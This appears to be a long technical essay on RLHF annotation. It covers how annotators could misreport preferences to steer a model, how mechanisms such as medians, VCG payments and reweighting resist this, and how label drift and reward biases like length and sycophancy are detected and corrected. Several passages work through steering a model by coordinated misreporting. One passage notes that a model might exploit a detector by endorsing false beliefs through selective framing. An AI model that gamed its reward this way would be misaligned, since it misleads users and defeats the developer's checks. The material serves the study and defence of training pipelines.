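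*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test, adapted from earlier work in economics. A method is strategyproof exactly when, for each annotator, the other people's reports fix a menu of outcomes and the method selects that annotator's favourite from it. Under the median, if the other two annotators report scores of 2 and 6, the third has a menu running from 2 to 6. If the third annotator wants 7, the median gives 6, the closest available outcome. Under the mean, the same annotator could also get 6 by misreporting, but an honest report gives only 5.

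Annotators can exaggerate their preferences even though preference labels contain no scores. Someone who slightly prefers brief answers might honestly choose the brief one in 60 of 100 similar pairs. If they choose it all 100 times instead, they appear to have a very strong preference.

Annotators can also lie about answers other than their favourite. In the earlier example of a divided population, 60% ranked three answers A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A. The reward model put B first because it ranks by Borda count. If slightly more than a third of the majority pretend to prefer C to B, B's average win rate drops below A's 60%, and A, their favourite, takes first place. An and Du add that people can influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide.

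### Pretending to be worse off

Some methods try to serve people who disagree by fitting a separate reward model to each annotator or group. One of them, MaxMin-RLHF, then chooses the policy that gives the worst-off person or group the highest reward. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) uses a two-person example to show that people can gain by appearing worse off than they are.

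Each output has two features, say practical content and warmth, and an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of the two. The first annotator has weights (1, 0) and so cares only about practical content, while the second has weights (½, ½). Output *a* has features (½, ½), and output *b* has features (¾, 0).

| Report | Reward from *a* | Reward from *b* |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator, honest: (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
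| Second annotator, honest: (½, ½) | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| First annotator, false: (½, −½) | 0 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, the lower of the two rewards is 0.5 under *a* and 0.375 under *b*, so MaxMin-RLHF chooses *a*. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth and reports (½, −½), the lower reward falls to 0 under *a* and stays at 0.375 under *b*. MaxMin-RLHF then chooses *b*, and the first annotator's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

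Kleine Buening and colleagues use the false report (1, −1), which has the same effect if the model must always give the same output. If the model may alternate, this report makes it give *b* only four times in seven, and the first annotator's true reward averages 9/14, or about 0.64. The report (½, −½) works in both cases. If the model gives *b* with probability p, the first annotator seems to receive 3p/8 and the second ½ − p/8. The first figure never exceeds the second, so the method raises p to 1.

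The lie can be subtle. When two outputs differ only by one unit of warmth, the first annotator's false labels would favour the colder output 62% of the time, compared with 50% for honest labels.

The example also shows a weakness in MaxMin-RLHF that remains even when annotators are honest. The method compares how well off different people are, but pairwise labels show only how each person values one output relative to another. The comparison works here only because the model sets the value of an output with neither feature to zero for everyone.

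### How much damage can one annotator do?

Kleine Buening and colleagues report that a single strategic annotator can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare", where social welfare is the average reward across annotators. They prove this for Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that estimates each annotator's reward function and maximises a cautious estimate of their combined reward.

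In a version of their construction with eleven annotators, ten each value answer A at just under 1 and answer B at zero. The eleventh values A at zero and B at 0.01. If everyone reports honestly, the method chooses A, for a total reward of almost 10. But B also has a feature that none of the eleven cares about. The eleventh annotator claims to value this feature so highly that B seems worth slightly more to that annotator than A is worth to the other ten combined. The method then switches to B, and the true total falls to 0.01.

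The proof assumes unlimited labels, so the method learns every reported preference perfectly. It also assumes that the method accepts a reported preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. If nobody could report a value above 1, A would win by about ten to one.

Ordinary RLHF limits individual influence in a similar way, because it pools the labels and each annotator supplies only some of them. If the ten annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, as a score difference of 1 implies, and the eleventh always chooses B, A still wins 66% of the comparisons. The result is therefore a reason for serious concern about methods that estimate how much each person cares, but it does not show that one annotator could control the outcome of a conventional project.

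### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in general, no method both rules out manipulation and finds the best policy. With k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case.

The proof treats RLHF as an election in which the candidates are answers. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, if a strategyproof voting rule doesn't use chance and at least three candidates can win, it must always elect one particular voter's favourite. Strategyproof rules that use chance do little better, because they must be lotteries over rules that either follow a single voter or choose between two fixed candidates.

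Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to each of them. The compromise has a total value of 9.9, while each favourite has a total of about 1. A rule that follows a single annotator picks that person's favourite. A rule that chooses between two fixed answers can pick the compromise only if it is one of the two, which becomes less likely as the number of possible answers grows. So a strategyproof method can guarantee only about a tenth of the best total.

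With 1,000 annotators, the theorem limits the guarantee to at most 0.1%, but that is for the least favourable set of preferences. If most annotators wanted the same answer, following a randomly chosen annotator would lose very little. The theorem also covers only methods that use no payments, accept any preferences people might have and leave no incentive to lie, however small. An and Du note that training a neural network to combine preferences does not avoid the underlying voting theorem, although a developer can measure how often manipulation succeeds and train the network to resist it.

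### Taking the median of each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their impossibility result by assuming that training can set each feature of the model's answers independently, so that the achievable combinations form a box.

Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first estimates each annotator's feature weights from that person's labels, with a margin of error. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes the labels most probable. The algorithm then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across all the medians that the margins of error allow.

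If the algorithm had everyone's exact weights, it would increase a feature as far as possible when the median weight was positive and reduce it as far as possible when the median was negative. An annotator who likes warmth has nothing to gain by misreporting when the median is already positive. When the median is negative, exaggerating that preference does not change it. This amounts to a majority vote on the direction of each feature, and annotators can never do better than to report honestly.

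With a limited number of labels, errors in the estimated weights can change a median's sign, which gives annotators some reason to misreport. The most an annotator can gain is proportional to

κ · √(d/n)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of labels from that annotator, and κ is larger when those labels reveal little about some of the policies the developer might choose. Quadrupling the labels halves the possible gain. For ordinary training, guarantees need labels that are informative about the best policy. This one needs labels that are informative about every policy, because a false report could lead to any of them.

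The guarantee applies only to annotators who misreport by labelling as an honest person with different weights would, not to those who decide pair by pair which labels to reverse.

The box assumption is hard to satisfy, since features such as length and detail tend to change together. Without it, annotators can manipulate the median even if the algorithm has all the reported weights. The two outputs in the MaxMin example do not form a box. Suppose three annotators have weights (3, 1), (2, 2) and (8, 5). The median weights are (3, 2), so *a* scores 2.5 and *b* scores 2.25. The first annotator prefers *b*, by 2.25 to 2. If they report (8, 1), the median becomes (8, 2), and *b* scores 6 to *a*'s 5.

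**The welfare loss.** Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss of welfare by the sum of two terms, again ignoring logarithmic factors:

√(d/k) + κ\* · k · √(d/n)

The second term comes from estimating the weights, and κ\* measures how well the labels cover the best policy. The second term is multiplied by k, so doubling the number of annotators requires four times as many labels from each one to keep the term constant.

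The first term is the loss from using a median instead of a mean. According to the preprint's proof, the two converge as the number of annotators grows, which is true if preferences are spread symmetrically but not if they are skewed. In the example of the assistant whose users mostly dislike reading about the Pell Grant, if 80% of annotators give the topic a weight of −0.1 and the 20% who need the grant give it a weight of 2, the mean is 0.32 and the median is −0.1. Recruiting thousands more people in the same proportions would not change either figure, so using the median would still remove the topic. The median resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, so it disadvantages small groups with urgent needs.

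**Voting on each decision.** Wojtowicz and colleagues treat a model's behaviour as a long series of choices between two options. For each choice, their method counts only which option each person prefers, for example by majority vote. Annotators therefore gain nothing by exaggerating, and there is no third option to misrank. The method is strategyproof but, like the median, ignores how strongly people hold their preferences.

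Following one randomly chosen annotator is also strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary RLHF approaches this rule if annotators always choose the option they prefer, however slightly, and each supplies the same share of labels on every kind of question. Everyone's preferences already count at full strength, so no one can exaggerate them. The result applies to a model that reproduces the annotators' choices in the right proportions, and strong optimisation would change those proportions. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that the method receives people's reported preferences directly rather than estimating them from noisy labels.

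### Payments and reweighting

A developer who can charge people for their influence can take into account how strongly they hold their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to fine-tune models with payments based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Participants report how much they value each outcome, the developer picks the outcome with the highest total, and each participant pays for any loss that their report causes the others.

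The outputs are again *a* and *b*, but the second annotator now cares only about warmth, with weights (0, 1). With honest reports, *a* has a total value of 1 and *b* has 0.75. If the first annotator claims weights of (1, −1), the total for *a* falls to 0.5 and the developer chooses *b*. The first annotator gains 0.25 from the switch but must pay 0.5, the amount the second annotator loses, so lying leaves the first annotator 0.25 worse off.

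Under VCG, the developer does not need to know which output is better, but everyone must state their values in money. This is an odd thing to ask of people working for pay, although the developer could deduct the charge from their wages. VCG is also vulnerable to collusion. If two annotators make the same false claim and either claim would be enough to change the outcome, withdrawing just one would leave the outcome the same, so neither annotator pays. And a wealthy organisation might consider the charge a fair price for influence over a popular model.

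Reweighting gives more influence to annotators whose past reports were accurate. Hao and Duan design such a mechanism for apps that collect reports from phone users. In their example, a navigation app asks workers how likely it is that a road is congested, and uses the weighted average of their answers as training data. Road sensors later reveal the truth, and the app multiplies each worker's weight by

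1 − α · (average squared error)

where α controls how quickly weights fall. Squared error makes honesty the best policy for anyone who wants to keep a high weight. A worker who thinks congestion is 60% likely expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6, 0.28 from reporting 0.8 and 0.40 from reporting 1.

Small changes to the formula can undo this. Hao and Duan consider a rule that gives a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 to other reports within 0.5, and zero to the rest. The same worker would expect a weight of 0.3 from reporting honestly and 0.6 from reporting 0.8. A standard method called Hedge, which shrinks weights exponentially, also rewards exaggeration. With α = 1 and only one question, a worker who is 80% sure does best by reporting about 90%.

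Hao and Duan prove that their mechanism's average error approaches that of the most accurate worker, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. The median has no such guarantee, because it gives the best-informed worker no extra influence. Even if 5% of the mechanism's checks are wrong, the report that earns a worker the most weight is within five percentage points of what that worker believes. But the experiments used simulated workers and radio measurements, so they do not show how people would respond.

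The mechanism also assumes that workers want influence or pay for its own sake. Someone who wants the model to give a particular answer might accept a lower weight to misreport on the few questions they care about. No sensor can reveal whether a reply was too blunt or an essay well written, and developers need annotators for these kinds of judgement.

| Approach | What the developer must observe | What annotators are assumed to want |
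|---|---|---|
| Median of feature weights | Enough labels from each identified annotator to estimate their weights | A model with the features they prefer |
| Vote on each decision | Which of two options each annotator prefers | A model that makes the choices they prefer |
| VCG payments | The value each annotator places on every outcome, in money | The best combination of model and money |
| Reweighting by accuracy | Numerical reports from the same workers over time, and verified answers | More influence or pay |

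### Who has enough influence to try?

In ordinary pooled training, an annotator's influence depends mainly on their share of the relevant labels. Suppose annotators would otherwise split evenly between two answers, everyone labels the same number of pairs, and the people who misreport always choose the same answer. With the penalty weight of 0.05 from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, training to the exact optimum would have these effects:

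| Who misreports | Pooled preference | Score difference | Increase in the odds of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator in 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.002 | 4% |
| A group of 50 in 1,000 | 52.5% | 0.10 | About 7 times |
| One annotator in five | 60% | 0.41 | About 3,300 times |

Real training would not reach these optimum figures, but the differences between the rows are large enough to matter. A single contractor among thousands has little reason to misreport, especially without knowing how colleagues label or how the developer will use the data. A coordinated group, however, needs only a small share of the workforce to influence the result.

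Small expert panels may be more vulnerable to misreporting. In the study of research reports described earlier, which used three experts per pair, two experts disagreed on about 29% of pairs. If the developer takes a majority vote, the third expert decides those pairs. Experts are also more likely than most contractors to care what a model says about their field, and perhaps to know how their labels will be used.

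A large workforce can contain small panels that nobody planned. If only four annotators on a project read Icelandic, each supplies about a quarter of the labels on Icelandic answers, however large the workforce is. The 2020 project collected a label from only one person for most pairs.

Each person contributes only a tiny share of the votes or ratings collected through public voting sites and feedback buttons, but people can choose when to take part, and an organised group can recruit others who agree with it. If the site cannot tell whether several accounts belong to one person, a few people can also act as a large group. A rule such as the median limits the influence of each account but does not protect against someone who controls many of them.

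### From possibility to evidence

These calculations show that annotators could gain influence by misreporting, but not that they do. Kleine Buening and colleagues present deliberate steering as something annotators "might" do, for example to reinforce narratives they favour, and their results are entirely theoretical. An and Du list resistance to strategic annotators and users as an open problem.

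Evidence from other settings shows that people misreport when they benefit from it. Hao and Duan cite research on weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain, and interpret this as an attempt to gain influence over a combined forecast. They also cite studies of MTurk workers who lied about their demographic group or the devices they owned to qualify for better-paid tasks. The MTurk cases are good evidence that some annotators lie for money. Neither the forecasters nor the workers were trying to change how an AI model behaves.

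A biased model is poor evidence of manipulation, because honest labels can produce one too. When OpenAI explained the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, it blamed the way it had used people's ratings and did not suggest that anyone had coordinated them. A group that successfully steered a model might also leave labels that look like ordinary disagreement.

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, a strategic annotator's labels have exactly the same distribution as those of an honest annotator with different preferences, so no statistical test of the labels could tell the two apart. An annotator who always chooses the answer that favours one political party may be trying to steer the model, or may sincerely think those answers are better. An investigator would need evidence from outside the labels to establish intent, such as messages in which annotators agreed how to vote.

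## How can a shift in the labels be detected and corrected?

A developer can detect a shift in the labels by having annotators judge the same answers at different times, although confirming a small shift takes thousands of labels. Correcting a shift is harder, because the developer cannot tell from the labels alone whether the earlier or the later standard was better, and because several common remedies do not remove any bias that all the annotators share.

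### Finding out what has changed

Suppose annotators chose the longer of two answers in 55% of comparisons in March and 62% in June. These percentages alone are not enough to identify the cause. The annotators may have grown fonder of long answers, the vendor may have hired people who always liked them, the model's long answers may have improved, users may have begun asking questions that need more explanation, or the developer may have rewritten the instructions.

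Anchor pairs rule out some of these explanations. An anchor pair is a prompt and two answers that the developer keeps unchanged and mixes, unmarked, into later batches. Unlike a gold question, it needs no correct answer, so it also works for matters of taste. If annotators choose the longer answer more often on the anchors too, the cause must be the annotators or their instructions, because the prompts and answers haven't changed.

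Hidden repeats are pairs that the same person has already judged. A net change in one direction on these pairs means that individual annotators have changed their standards. The developer can also have new and long-serving annotators label the same pairs in the same week to see whether turnover has changed the average standard.

| What changed | Anchor pairs | Repeats by the same people | New and long-serving annotators on the same pairs |
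|---|---|---|---|
| Individual annotators' standards | Choices shift | Net shift | May differ, if newcomers have not drifted |
| The workforce | Choices shift | No net shift | Differ |
| The answers or prompts | No shift | No net shift | No new difference |
| The instructions | Choices shift | Net shift | No new difference |

Drift and new instructions can produce similar results in these checks. To separate them, the developer could give the new instructions to a randomly chosen half of the annotators first. If both halves label the same anchors, the difference between them measures the effect of the instructions, and a change over time in the half still using the old instructions suggests drift.

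An anchor pair can reveal a change in taste only for something that differs between its two answers, so two equally long answers can't show a growing preference for length. Pairs on which nearly all annotators agree are also poor anchors, because a shift in taste barely changes their labels. Annotators may eventually recognise an anchor, so the developer should replace the set a few pairs at a time, keeping enough old pairs to compare each batch with the last.

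### What two projects' checks could detect

Stiennon and colleagues used a looser version of this idea in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. As a control, they kept comparing a baseline model's summaries with human-written ones, instead of repeating identical pairs. They reported that the preference rate stayed constant "within noise" but did not publish the rates.

The baseline also changed during the project. The final training data compare human-written summaries with four successive small baselines: 5,404 comparisons for the first, 12,779 for the second, 438 for the third and 1,335 for the fourth. If a later baseline was better, annotators with a constant standard should have preferred it more often, so a drift towards the human-written summaries could have left the rate flat. With only 438 comparisons, the team could have reliably detected only a shift of about seven percentage points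 or more, even if it had known the earlier rate exactly.

For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, two of its authors, called A1 and A2, each judged whether 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" were annoying. Within each batch, 40 items from early in each annotator's sequence reappeared later under new identifiers. A1 gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated items and A2 to 67. A1 changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, while A2 changed two to "annoying" and none away. These small net changes suggest little drift within a batch.

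The repeats could not reveal drift between batches, because both showings of an item fell within the same batch. A2 was the annotator described earlier whose rate of annoyance rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between the batches. The overlap between annotators helps here, because A1 labelled the same items and found 11.5% of the recent ones annoying in the first batch and 11.6% in the second. The second batch was therefore probably not more annoying in general.

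The jump is barely statistically significant by a simple test (p is about 0.045), with roughly 250 recent items in the first batch and 400 in the second. Repeats spanning both batches would have been a better check, but 80 of them would have been too few. If annotators changed labels into or out of "annoying" as often as A1 did, reliably detecting a shift of this size would take about 350 repeats.

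A1 may have drifted too. All four of A1's "annoying" labels for papers from 2019 came from the second batch, and A1 reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase with practice. Only two people labelled the papers, they were judging annoyance, and both expected recent papers to annoy them more, so the size of the changes is weak evidence about preference labelling.

### How many labels a check needs

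To compare two batches of independent labels, with an 80% chance of detecting a real shift and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number needed in each batch is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the preference rates before and after the shift. The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 sets the chance of detection. For a move from 50% to 53%, n is about 4,400. That is 7% of the 2020 project's entire dataset, for one batch.

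Correlated errors increase the number of labels needed in proportion to the design effect introduced earlier. If each team has 100 people who give one label each, and errors within a team have a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is about 2.

| Shift to detect | Independent labels per batch | Labels per batch with a design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 53% | 4,400 | 8,700 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,600 | 3,100 |
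| 50% to 60% | 390 | 770 |

A shift is easier to detect on anchor pairs that divide annotators evenly. The shift that moves a preference from 50% to 53% would move one of 95% to only 95.5%, and detecting that would take about 24,000 labels per batch. Hidden repeats also require fewer labels, because they remove stable differences between people and between pairs from the comparison. If annotators change 26% of their answers when they see items again, as in the two-week study described earlier, detecting a three-point shift takes about 2,300 pairs labelled twice. That is about 4,500 labels in total, compared with 8,700 for two independent batches.

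A developer who watches many features at once needs more labels. Testing 20 independent features at the 5% level would produce one false alarm per check on average if nothing had changed. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number of labels needed to detect a three-point shift from 4,400 per batch to about 8,300. Most projects can therefore expect to detect only large shifts quickly.

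### Why stable agreement is weak evidence

Many developers track how often annotators agree, but agreement can stay constant while preferences reverse. If 60% of annotators prefer the detailed answer in March and only 40% do in June, two randomly chosen annotators agree 52% of the time in both months, because 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 whichever answer the majority prefers. If the share preferring the detailed answer rises from 50% to 53%, agreement rises by less than 0.2 percentage points.

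Checking annotators' labels against the researchers' current judgements helps only if the researchers have not drifted with the annotators. Comparing new labels with judgements the researchers recorded at the start is safer.

Agreement can also fall without any drift if the comparisons get harder. In the 2020 project, the researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest comparisons and 65% of the hardest. The hardest were between two summaries from a single model that the team had already optimised against a reward model. The training data for the first reward model contained no such comparisons, and the data for the last contained more than 8,000. A developer could easily have mistaken the effect of these harder pairs for a decline in the annotators' work.

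### Retraining annotators and discarding labels

Retraining annotators moves their future labels back towards the developer's intended standard. It can remove the misspecification caused by annotators departing from that standard, and it may reduce random error, but it cannot fix a fault in the standard itself. Earlier labels also stay the same unless the developer pays people to judge some of those pairs again.

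Stiennon and colleagues showed annotators examples of disagreements and sometimes discussed them on video calls. Discussion raises agreement, and the researchers themselves agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. That rate would be the same whether they had corrected each other's mistakes or some had deferred to others.

In that project, the team's attempts to filter out suspect labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators were unsure of were less useful than confident ones but still worth keeping, and excluding annotators with poor agreement did not help. Filtering leaves fewer labels, which increases estimation error, and it does not remove any bias the remaining annotators share. However, the team measured accuracy on labels from the same workforce, so this result cannot show whether filtering reduced a shared bias.

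### Modelling each annotator separately

Instead of discarding an unusual annotator's labels, a developer can estimate how that person differs from the others. In the earlier example about confident answers, annotator a might score an answer as

s_a(y) = U(y) + d_a · C(y)

where C(y) marks confident answers, as before, and d_a is that person's own bonus for confidence.

This model can account for turnover. Suppose one group of annotators has a bonus of 0 and another a bonus of 2, and the second group grows from 20% to 50% of the workforce. When two answers are equally good, the confident one's win rate across all annotators rises from 58% to 69%, although no individual annotator has changed. A model fitted using the identity of the annotator behind each label would give the same two bonuses throughout, and the developer could then decide how much weight to give each group.

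A bias common to all the annotators remains, because the labels determine only how the bonuses differ from one another. If we add 1 to every annotator's bonus and subtract C(y) from U(y), each score stays exactly the same:

[U(y) − C(y)] + (d_a + 1) · C(y) = U(y) + d_a · C(y)

However many labels the developer collects, they cannot distinguish these two descriptions from the labels alone. The developer needs other evidence, such as expert judgements of whether confident answers are really better.

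Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research by Davani and colleagues in which models that preserved individual annotators' perspectives sometimes outperformed majority votes on subjective tasks. Such models need enough labels from each person. With 100 comparisons between equally good answers, the standard error of one annotator's bonus is at least 0.2, larger than the 0.12 that corresponds to a three-point shift. The models also need a record of who supplied each label, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets do not reliably include one.

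### Giving recent labels more weight

Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. A developer who expects standards to change could weight recent labels more heavily, for example by halving a label's weight with each new batch. This reduces the error from out-of-date labels but increases estimation error, because it uses the older data less.

Suppose each batch has 1,000 comparisons between equally good answers, only one of them confident, and the annotators' bonus for confidence rises by 0.02 per batch. After 20 batches, the approximate errors in estimating the current bonus are:

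| Weighting | Error from old labels | Random error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All batches equally | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 20% less weight for each earlier batch | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Half as much weight for each earlier batch | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Latest batch only | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Halving works best here, but only for estimating the annotators' current standard. Favouring recent labels makes sense when users' needs have changed or the instructions have improved, but it gives up the protection of older labels when annotators have picked up a bad habit.

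A more flexible method estimates a separate bonus for each period, much as the Rasch models described earlier estimate severity over time. The developer can then choose which period's bonus to use, or remove the change since the first batch. Like the model of individual annotators, this method can estimate changes in the bonus but not its correct level, which has to come from elsewhere. The developer also still needs anchor pairs, because without them a change in how often confident answers are correct could look like a change in taste.

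For tasks with known answers, Mou and colleagues developed a system that either answers a question itself or passes it to a human expert, depending partly on whether the expert was recently right. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, learns how the expert's accuracy tends to change. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, the system was more accurate than one that did not account for time, although the experts were simulated.

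The method assumes that the correct answers do not change, so any change in accuracy must come from the expert. For preference labels, the developer would need gold questions or anchors with settled answers in place of the known answers. Even then, the system could avoid only an annotator's temporary lapses. It also gets new evidence about an expert only when it passes them a question, so it may not detect that someone it has stopped consulting has recovered.

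### Penalising a known bias

If a developer knows which feature annotators overvalue, it can subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that has it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. For one prompt at optimisation pressure β, it is

λ* = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)}

Here m₁ and m₀ are, as before, the base policy's averages of e^(βr̂) among agreeing and correcting answers. A penalty of λ multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ). Training leaves the rate of agreement unchanged when the two averages are equal, and solving m₁e^(−βλ) = m₀ gives the formula. This penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result among all policies that agree with the user no more often than the base policy does.

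The same algebra works for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. In the earlier worked example, where most confident answers are wrong, a confidence bonus of 1 requires a penalty of at least 0.43 at β = 1.

| Penalty on confidence | Confident answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 61% |
| 0.43, the smallest that stops the increase | 50% | 66% |
| 1, which cancels the whole bonus | 36% | 73% |

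The smallest penalty therefore stops the model from becoming more confident but leaves more than half the bonus in place. An accurate reward would have made the model less confident than it was at the start. Similarly, a model that already agrees with mistaken users too often could stay as sycophantic as before. The smallest penalty also depends on β and is 0.59 at β = 3, so a penalty chosen for light training would be too small for heavier training.

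Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, although the rate may rise on some prompts and fall on others. They did not test their own minimal penalty, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

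Any such penalty needs a detector for agreement. The developer also has to know when the user is wrong, since penalising agreement with a correct user would make the model less accurate. Shapira and colleagues suggest using an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a probe of the model's internal activations as the detector. They warn that training could exploit the detector's mistakes. For example, the model might learn to endorse a false belief through selective framing that the detector misses.

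### Averaging several reward models

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors that differ between them. If model k gives the score U + b + e_k, the average of n models is

U + b + (e₁ + … + e_n) / n

When the estimation errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging ten models reduces the combined error to 0.16 but does not change the misspecification b. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training on such an average approaches the result of training on the ideal reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Adding more models does not reduce a bias that all of them share.

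Estimation errors are often shared too, because reward models trained on the same labels reproduce the chance errors in those labels. If the errors of ten models have a correlation of 0.3, combining the models reduces the error only from 0.5 to 0.30, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.27.

Averaging still helps with errors that arise during training. Stiennon and colleagues found that the order of the data and the random starting values affected their reward models, so they trained between three and ten versions and kept the best. Training one model on each period's labels could also help to detect drift, because the models should disagree about answers with features that annotators have come to value more or less. Averaging those models would produce a compromise between the old and new standards.

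### Why a fixed test set cannot confirm a correction

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that such a test cannot show whether the correction will succeed. They consider corrections that make the reward depend less on one unwanted feature, such as length, and classify the results by what happens after training:

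| Effect on true quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The proof uses four cases that have the same reward, correction and test set and differ only in the base policy. Every possible score on the test set is therefore the same in all four, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer. Yet one case is a success, one a contaminated success, one a substitution and one an overcorrection.

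The effect of removing a bonus depends on the base policy. Suppose annotators have given long answers a bonus of 1 and confident answers a bonus of 0.5, and the developer removes the length bonus. Two base models each write half their answers long and half short. In the first model, length and confidence are unrelated, and training at β = 1 makes 62% of its answers confident with or without the length bonus. In the second model, 80% of long answers are hesitant and 80% of short ones are confident. Removing the length bonus raises the share of confident answers after training from 48% to 62%, because the bonus had favoured long answers, which are mostly hesitant. A test set chosen in advance would give the same results for both models, since it does not depend on what either of them writes.

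Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern in real training. They trained a language model with three billion parameters against a public reward model, using a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). They did four runs at each setting. When the penalty went from 0 to 8 points, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%.

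The runs without a penalty did not have these problems, so the penalty caused them. It is less clear that training began to increase confidence instead of length, as the paper's account implies, because shorter answers may just leave less room for caveats and working. Either way, a developer who had checked only length and the multiple-choice test would have judged the correction a success.

The same team re-tested a length correction published by Huang and colleagues in 2025. On one test set, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. This figure pooled answers to different questions, whereas training depends on differences between answers to the same question. Within individual questions, all four leading reward models now tended to give shorter answers higher rewards, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before.

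To detect such failures, a developer can generate new answers with both the original and the corrected reward, either through a short training run or by choosing the best of several candidates, and then compare the two sets for quality and unwanted features. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough to distinguish the outcomes in their table. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing on two or more base models from different families. The scale of the reward matters too, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β but leaves the ranking of test answers unchanged.

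Sycophancy is worth tracking when correcting for length, because a length penalty could favour flattery. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and prompt. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough evidence to confirm success by their criteria. Five made true quality worse in at least one setting, though for two of these the harm appeared only in the team's own re-tests. Another twelve improved quality after optimisation, but their papers did not report all the other features needed to rule out a new bias.

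Testing on a model's own answers also has limits. The proof assumes that the developer can measure true quality and has listed every unwanted feature that might change. If the annotators who judge the new answers share the original bias, they may approve of a model that exploits it. Lamparth and colleagues also show that the same correction method can succeed or fail depending on the data the developer used to estimate the bias, including whether people or AI judges supplied the labels. A penalty estimated before annotators drifted may therefore be the wrong size afterwards.

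### Written rubrics and AI judges

A written rubric can make criterion drift easier to find. If annotators score accuracy, completeness and tone separately, the developer can see which scores have moved and can keep the weights fixed when combining them. One rubric from the 2020 summarisation project capped accuracy at 5 out of 7 for any summary that contained something absent from the original post. A rule like this leaves little room for personal judgement, but giving a 4 instead of a 5 depended on whether the addition was "substantial", and annotators' idea of what counts as substantial could still drift.

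Rubrics usually produce a separate score for each answer, so if an annotator scores two answers months apart, severity drift does not cancel out as it would in a direct comparison. A rubric also cannot correct for a quality that its authors left out or weighted badly.

Written principles can have side effects too. The study of annoying phrasing used a public dataset whose creators had randomly assigned principles to AI models writing answers. A principle of honesty made the models use "rather than" more often, although it had nothing to do with that phrase.

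AI judges do not get tired, and they can label anchor pairs cheaply. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing some human feedback with explicit rules or AI oversight, because annotators' preferences can produce sycophancy. The case for AI oversight is weaker if the judge learned from human preferences, since it may have learned the same bias. A single judge also applies its bias to every label. Asking it about one pair 1,000 times measures its preference more precisely but gives no new evidence about whether that preference is right.

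AI judges may also apply a definition consistently but differently from the person whose standard they are meant to follow. For *I would rather quit NLP*, Claude and GPT-6-sol identified passages in which authors declined to make a stronger claim about their own work. The two models agreed closely on 947 passages, with a kappa of 0.85, but on 80 passages that A1 also classified, kappa with A1 was only 0.47 for Claude and 0.38 for GPT-6-sol. This sample was harder than usual because it deliberately included passages on which the models disagreed. Giving the models a broader definition and 30 of A1's decisions as examples raised GPT-6-sol's kappa on the remaining 50 passages from 0.32 to 0.58 but left Claude's at 0.56.

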